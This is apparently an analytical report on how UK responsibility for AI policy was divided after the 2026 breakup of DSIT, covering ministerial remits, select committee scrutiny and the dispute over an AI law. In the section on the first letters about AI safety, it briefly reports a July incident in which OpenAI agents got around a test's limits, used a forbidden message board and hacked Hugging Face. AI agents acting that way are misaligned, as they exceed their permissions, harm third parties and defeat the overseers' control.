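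The government has yet to define a world-leading cluster or say which places have one. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) leaves its longer-term vision to a 10 Year Plan and the next spending review. Ministers will also have to decide in that review how much of the defence savings UKRI bears, so they will probably choose which fields to back and which to cut at the same time.

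## Who was responsible for AI after the breakup

Baroness Anderson told peers in July that Kanishka Narayan would be responsible for "the co-ordination and ownership of AI policy". She was largely right, because by November his published duties covered most of the government's work on AI. But he did not run the teams that build the government's digital services, and he depended on more senior ministers for money and legal powers. Lord Clement-Jones had asked which single department would own AI safety and regulation, and in December no single department did.

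### Narayan's powers and their limits

Narayan is a minister of state, the middle of the three ministerial ranks. Acts of Parliament normally give powers to a secretary of state, and lower-ranking ministers use them on their behalf. Narayan therefore works under Jonathan Reynolds in the business department (BIST) and under Louise Haigh in the Cabinet Office. He can appeal to the prime minister if either of them disagrees with him, but he cannot overrule them.

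His government page, *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*, lists nine duties in BIST and five in the Cabinet Office. His old post at DSIT had six, according to its page, *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State (Minister for AI and Online Safety)*. He gave up online safety and the Intellectual Property Office, which handles copyright policy, and took on AI strategy and the use of AI across the public sector. Some people had criticised his old remit as too wide, according to Sifted's *Kanishka Narayan named UK's first cabinet-level AI minister* (2026). He now has more duties, but nearly all of them concern AI.

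| Duty | Department | Senior minister | On Narayan's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI strategy, AI Taskforce, AI Security Institute, AI in the public sector | Cabinet Office | Haigh | Yes |
| AI Economics Institute, which studies AI's effects on jobs and public finances | Cabinet Office, with the Treasury | Haigh, with the chancellor | Yes |
| AI policy, AI Growth Zones, Sovereign AI, semiconductors, robotics | BIST | Reynolds | Yes |
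| UKRI, quantum technology | BIST | Reynolds | No |
| Government Digital Service, online safety, cyber-security, broadband | DCMS | Nandy | No |

Narayan's page lists "AI strategy" under the Cabinet Office and "AI policy" under BIST without explaining the difference. BIST's share covers growth, innovation and infrastructure, according to MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026). The overlap does little harm while one minister holds both posts, since Narayan can settle most disagreements between his two sets of officials. If a later reshuffle gave the posts to two people, they would have to agree on which work counts as strategy and which as policy.

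Anderson had cited Narayan's seat at Cabinet to reassure peers who feared a loss of momentum. Dods Political Intelligence's *Kanishka Narayan*, a consultancy's analysis of the appointment, asks whether it brings AI closer to the centre of decision-making or only makes one minister's job more prominent. AI's formal standing in Cabinet fell slightly, because the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, had been a full member and Narayan only attends. But Kendall also had to represent science, broadband and online safety there, whereas Narayan can concentrate on AI.

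Cabinet has little time for detailed disputes between departments, so ministers usually settle them in Cabinet committees, smaller groups whose decisions bind the whole government. In September Burnham cut the number of committees and sub-committees from 12 to seven, as Research Agenda reported, abolishing the digital and technology committee. None of the seven has a specific brief for science or technology.

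Narayan needs other ministers' agreement more often than Kendall did, because DSIT's work now belongs to three departments, but he has no regular committee for reaching it. This weakens the argument that a seat at Cabinet makes up for the loss of a department. He can go to Burnham or Haigh, or use the AI Taskforce to prepare a decision. But a taskforce cannot give orders to a secretary of state, and Burnham has time to settle only a few disputes between ministers.

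### How the split would affect one AI service

Suppose ministers wanted an AI assistant on GOV.UK to help people claim benefits, and university research into how often such assistants mislead users. The work and pensions department runs most benefits, so it would have to agree to the project whether or not DSIT existed. Before July, DSIT could have provided almost everything else, because it set AI policy, ran the Government Digital Service (GDS) and funded UKRI.

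The project would now involve four departments instead of two. The Cabinet Office would decide how it fitted the government's plans for AI in public services, and Narayan could approve that part. Staff would need to come from GDS, which runs GOV.UK and answers to Lisa Nandy at the culture department (DCMS). The research money would come from UKRI, through BIST. Narayan's duties at BIST include AI for science and the national computing resource for AI researchers, but not UKRI, which makes its own funding decisions anyway.

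If GDS were short of staff, Kendall could have told it to put the assistant ahead of other work, whereas Narayan would have to persuade Nandy, who has her own priorities for GDS, or ask Haigh or Burnham to intervene.

The new arrangement might be faster for projects that Burnham cared about, because his office can press the work and pensions department to take part, which DSIT could not. Ordinary projects would probably take longer, because officials would need agreement from more ministers and would be less likely to get the prime minister's attention.

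A company that wants to build AI data centres has a much simpler task. Narayan can be its single contact, because growth zones, semiconductors and public investment in AI firms are all on his BIST list. The breakup has left his role strongest on AI as an industry and weakest on AI in government, although the government had justified moving AI to the centre partly by the need to improve public services.

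### The reply to Onwurah's questions

Dame Chi Onwurah wrote to Haigh, Reynolds and Nandy seeking the details that Anderson had not given. Her letter is dated 3 August, and the committee published it the next day, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Correspondence from Chair to Cabinet Office* (2026). Onwurah asked whether a list of team moves published in the press was accurate, when each team would finish its move, and when ministers' portfolios would appear. She also asked whether there would still be ministers dedicated to digital infrastructure and online safety. Markson reports that she wanted answers by 21 August.

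The three secretaries of state replied on 8 September, 18 days late and seven weeks after the breakup. Koopman (2026) reported in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* that their letter still left a "small number of policy areas" without a department, and that some staff did not know where they would work. Some corporate functions, such as personnel and finance, also had no confirmed department. Ministers expected to finish these arrangements by the end of September, MLex reported. Departments were still negotiating some budget transfers at the end of October.

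The letter confirmed that DCMS would take digital government, cyber-security, digital skills, broadband and oversight of the technology sector. DCMS had already gained online safety in July. City AM also reported that Nandy would be responsible for the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator whose sponsor had been uncertain that summer. Ian Murray, a minister of state at DCMS, works on the department's digital brief, which includes digital transformation, digital inclusion and skills, according to Privacy Laws & Business.

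Digital infrastructure, one of the subjects Onwurah had asked about, is now split between two departments. DCMS has broadband and other communications networks, while BIST has AI infrastructure, and Narayan's duties there include data infrastructure and the growth zones for data centres. The split makes some sense because data centres need a large electricity supply and private investment, which are both closer to BIST's work. But they also need fast network connections, so the two departments will have to plan together.

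Neither the government's July fact sheet nor Narayan's page names the Incubator for AI separately, so it most likely moved to DCMS as part of GDS. That would leave Narayan responsible for increasing public sector use of AI without control of the team created to build the tools.

Seven weeks was a long time for thousands of officials to wait for basic information about their jobs, and the delay supports the critics who said the government had announced the change before working out the details. The delay matters less for AI policy, because the government had said on 22 July where AI strategy and the AI Security Institute would go, and the September letter did not change that.

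### Who scrutinises AI in the Commons

The split between departments also changed which MPs could hold ministers to account. House of Commons select committees usually each examine one department's spending, administration and policy. By 23 September Narayan was addressing Liam Byrne as chair of the new Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, so the Commons had made the change planned for 14 September. Onwurah's committee, renamed the Science and Technology Committee, formally covered only the Government Office for Science.

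Byrne's committee gained oversight of BIST's AI work, UKRI and the Sovereign AI Unit. Its remit is limited to BIST and its associated public bodies, so it does not cover the AI Security Institute and AI strategy, which are in the Cabinet Office, or GDS, which is in DCMS. Neither Byrne's committee nor Onwurah's therefore has formal responsibility for the Institute, although Byrne and Onwurah had both shown more interest in AI than most MPs.

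This problem is less serious in practice. Narayan is a BIST minister, so Byrne's committee can question him, and it can hardly discuss AI safety without discussing the Institute, which it did at length in November. The loss is greater for Onwurah's committee, which had spent years examining the digital government programme and had just reported on the damage caused by moving GDS in 2024. It can still write letters and hold hearings, but ministers have less reason to prioritise a committee that does not oversee their department.

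### The first letters about AI safety

On 4 September, ten days before her committee's remit was due to shrink, Onwurah wrote to Narayan about a July incident in which several OpenAI agents got around the limits of a test. The agents communicated through a message board they were not supposed to use, then hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and datasets. In her letter, which the House of Commons published as *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah asked what the incident meant for Britain's AI safety framework and what rules required companies to report such events. She also asked whether the companies' voluntary promises were still enough or whether the government was considering new legal requirements.

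The letter also raised a concern about the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which puts public money into cutting-edge research. Its chair, Matt Clifford, who had opposed the closure of DSIT, was taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic while staying at ARIA. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" because much of ARIA's research involves AI. She asked how the government had assessed the conflict and what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic.

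One advantage of the new post was that Onwurah could send all this to one minister. Narayan was in charge of the Institute and AI policy, and three days later he gave Parliament his written statement on recent AI incidents. But ARIA is not on his list of duties, so he could not deal with the second half of her letter without other ministers. She asked him to reply by 18 September.

Byrne wrote to Narayan on 16 September about AI regulation, having apparently heard that Narayan had written to Cabinet colleagues on the subject the week before. Narayan (2026) replied a week later that he had not, but had published an article in the Times, which he enclosed. He said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" and welcomed Byrne's plan for a hearing on trust and AI security.

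The government replied promptly and courteously but made no commitments. It is considering every option but has not said whether it thinks voluntary promises are enough, which was the most important question in Onwurah's letter.

### From "legislate where we need to" to the cyber-security bill

The government's policy on AI law had hardly changed since before the breakup. On 16 July, four days before Burnham took office, a minister told the Lords that the government would "legislate where we need to" and preferred rules suited to each use of AI (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A medical regulator, for example, would deal with AI in medicine and a financial regulator with AI in banking. Several peers pressed for something broader. One, who advises companies on technology, asked for an AI bill, arguing that a separate approach for each sector would leave gaps in accountability.

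The approach works best for harms that depend on how someone uses a model. It works less well for a model that can attack computer networks in any sector, because no single sector's regulator is responsible for the model itself.

In September, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to back a bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel to ban superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that humans might be unable to control. The government replied that this was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

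Narayan said at the Labour Party conference that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He argued that the country lacked the electricity and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a leading language model there. Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that he therefore would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

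That argument is weak. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Tech Policy Press that Narayan was "overstating the position", as Breese also reports. Developers can lawfully train models in Britain on material they own or have licensed. Copying without permission usually exposes them to a civil lawsuit, which is much less restrictive than a ban. More importantly, most of the companies building the most advanced models are American or Chinese, and a rule that stops them training in Britain does not stop them training elsewhere and selling the models to British customers. Narayan was also relying on copyright law, which he was no longer responsible for after giving up the Intellectual Property Office.

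In October the government nevertheless added a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let ministers inspect AI developers anywhere in the world, test their systems and require them to test their own models, with penalties for refusing. The power would work through supply chains. If an energy company or data centre relied on an AI model, the government could treat the model's developer as a critical supplier. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) objected that ministers had introduced the clause so late that Parliament would have only one real chance to examine it, on 26 October.

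Smith's complaint about procedure is fair whatever the merits of the clause, because a power to inspect foreign companies deserves more than a day's debate. The clause also shows how widely responsibility for AI had spread. It was the most direct power over AI developers that the government had proposed since July, yet it was in a bill about cyber-security, a subject the September letter had given to DCMS.

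### The dispute over an AI law

On 18 November, Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee set out the case for wider legislation in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identifies ten gaps in Britain's protection against the risks of AI. The country has no general legal framework for the most advanced models, no duty on companies to report serious incidents and no power to halt a dangerous release. The report also lists the lack of a legal right of access to models, which means the committee thought the October clause had not closed that gap.

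In its report, the committee praised the AI Security Institute but stressed that it is not a regulator, so companies do not have to act if its assessment of a model differs from their own. The committee asked the government for a strategy that combines targeted laws, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, rights for people affected by AI, criminal penalties for misuse and an international agreement. This strategy would involve at least three departments, because the Institute is in the Cabinet Office, BIST is responsible for business law and DCMS is responsible for online safety.

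Reynolds rejected the main demand on 6 December, telling the BBC that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty and that no country could pass such a law alone. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, reports that he worried most that Britain would pass a law and then lose access to the best models. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quotes him as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear.

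Reynolds's position is only just compatible with the October clause. He objected to requiring every advanced model to pass independent tests before release, whereas the clause would let ministers order tests in particular cases. That difference might not do much to reassure a company deciding whether to offer a model in Britain.

Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the US, companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the European Union. The EU has a general AI law and Britain does not. If that law explained the whole difference, it would have affected about four releases in every hundred. This supports Reynolds's view that regulation has drawbacks, but it does not suggest that Britain would lose most advanced models by passing a law. The loss could still be serious if the missing models were the ones Britain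 needed to find weaknesses in its own computer systems.

Byrne replied that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain. Countries do this with medicines and cars made abroad, and most manufacturers comply to keep their customers. AI companies might do the same, but Britain is a much smaller market than the US or the EU, so its threat to exclude a model is weaker.

Officials feared, more narrowly, that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created, according to a Guardian report that Constantin cites. Byrne's committee wanted a legal right of access because a company can withdraw voluntary access whenever it likes. Who is right depends on why companies cooperate now. If they value the Institute's expertise, a modest legal duty should not stop them cooperating. If they cooperate mainly to avoid regulation, the officials are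 right to worry about the immediate effect, but the Institute's access is also less secure than it looks.

With this argument, Reynolds gave the government's clearest answer on whether companies should have to submit their models for testing. The Institute, which runs the tests, is not in his department, and Narayan had answered the letters about AI safety. This does not prove that Reynolds controls the policy, since cabinet ministers often speak for the whole government in interviews.
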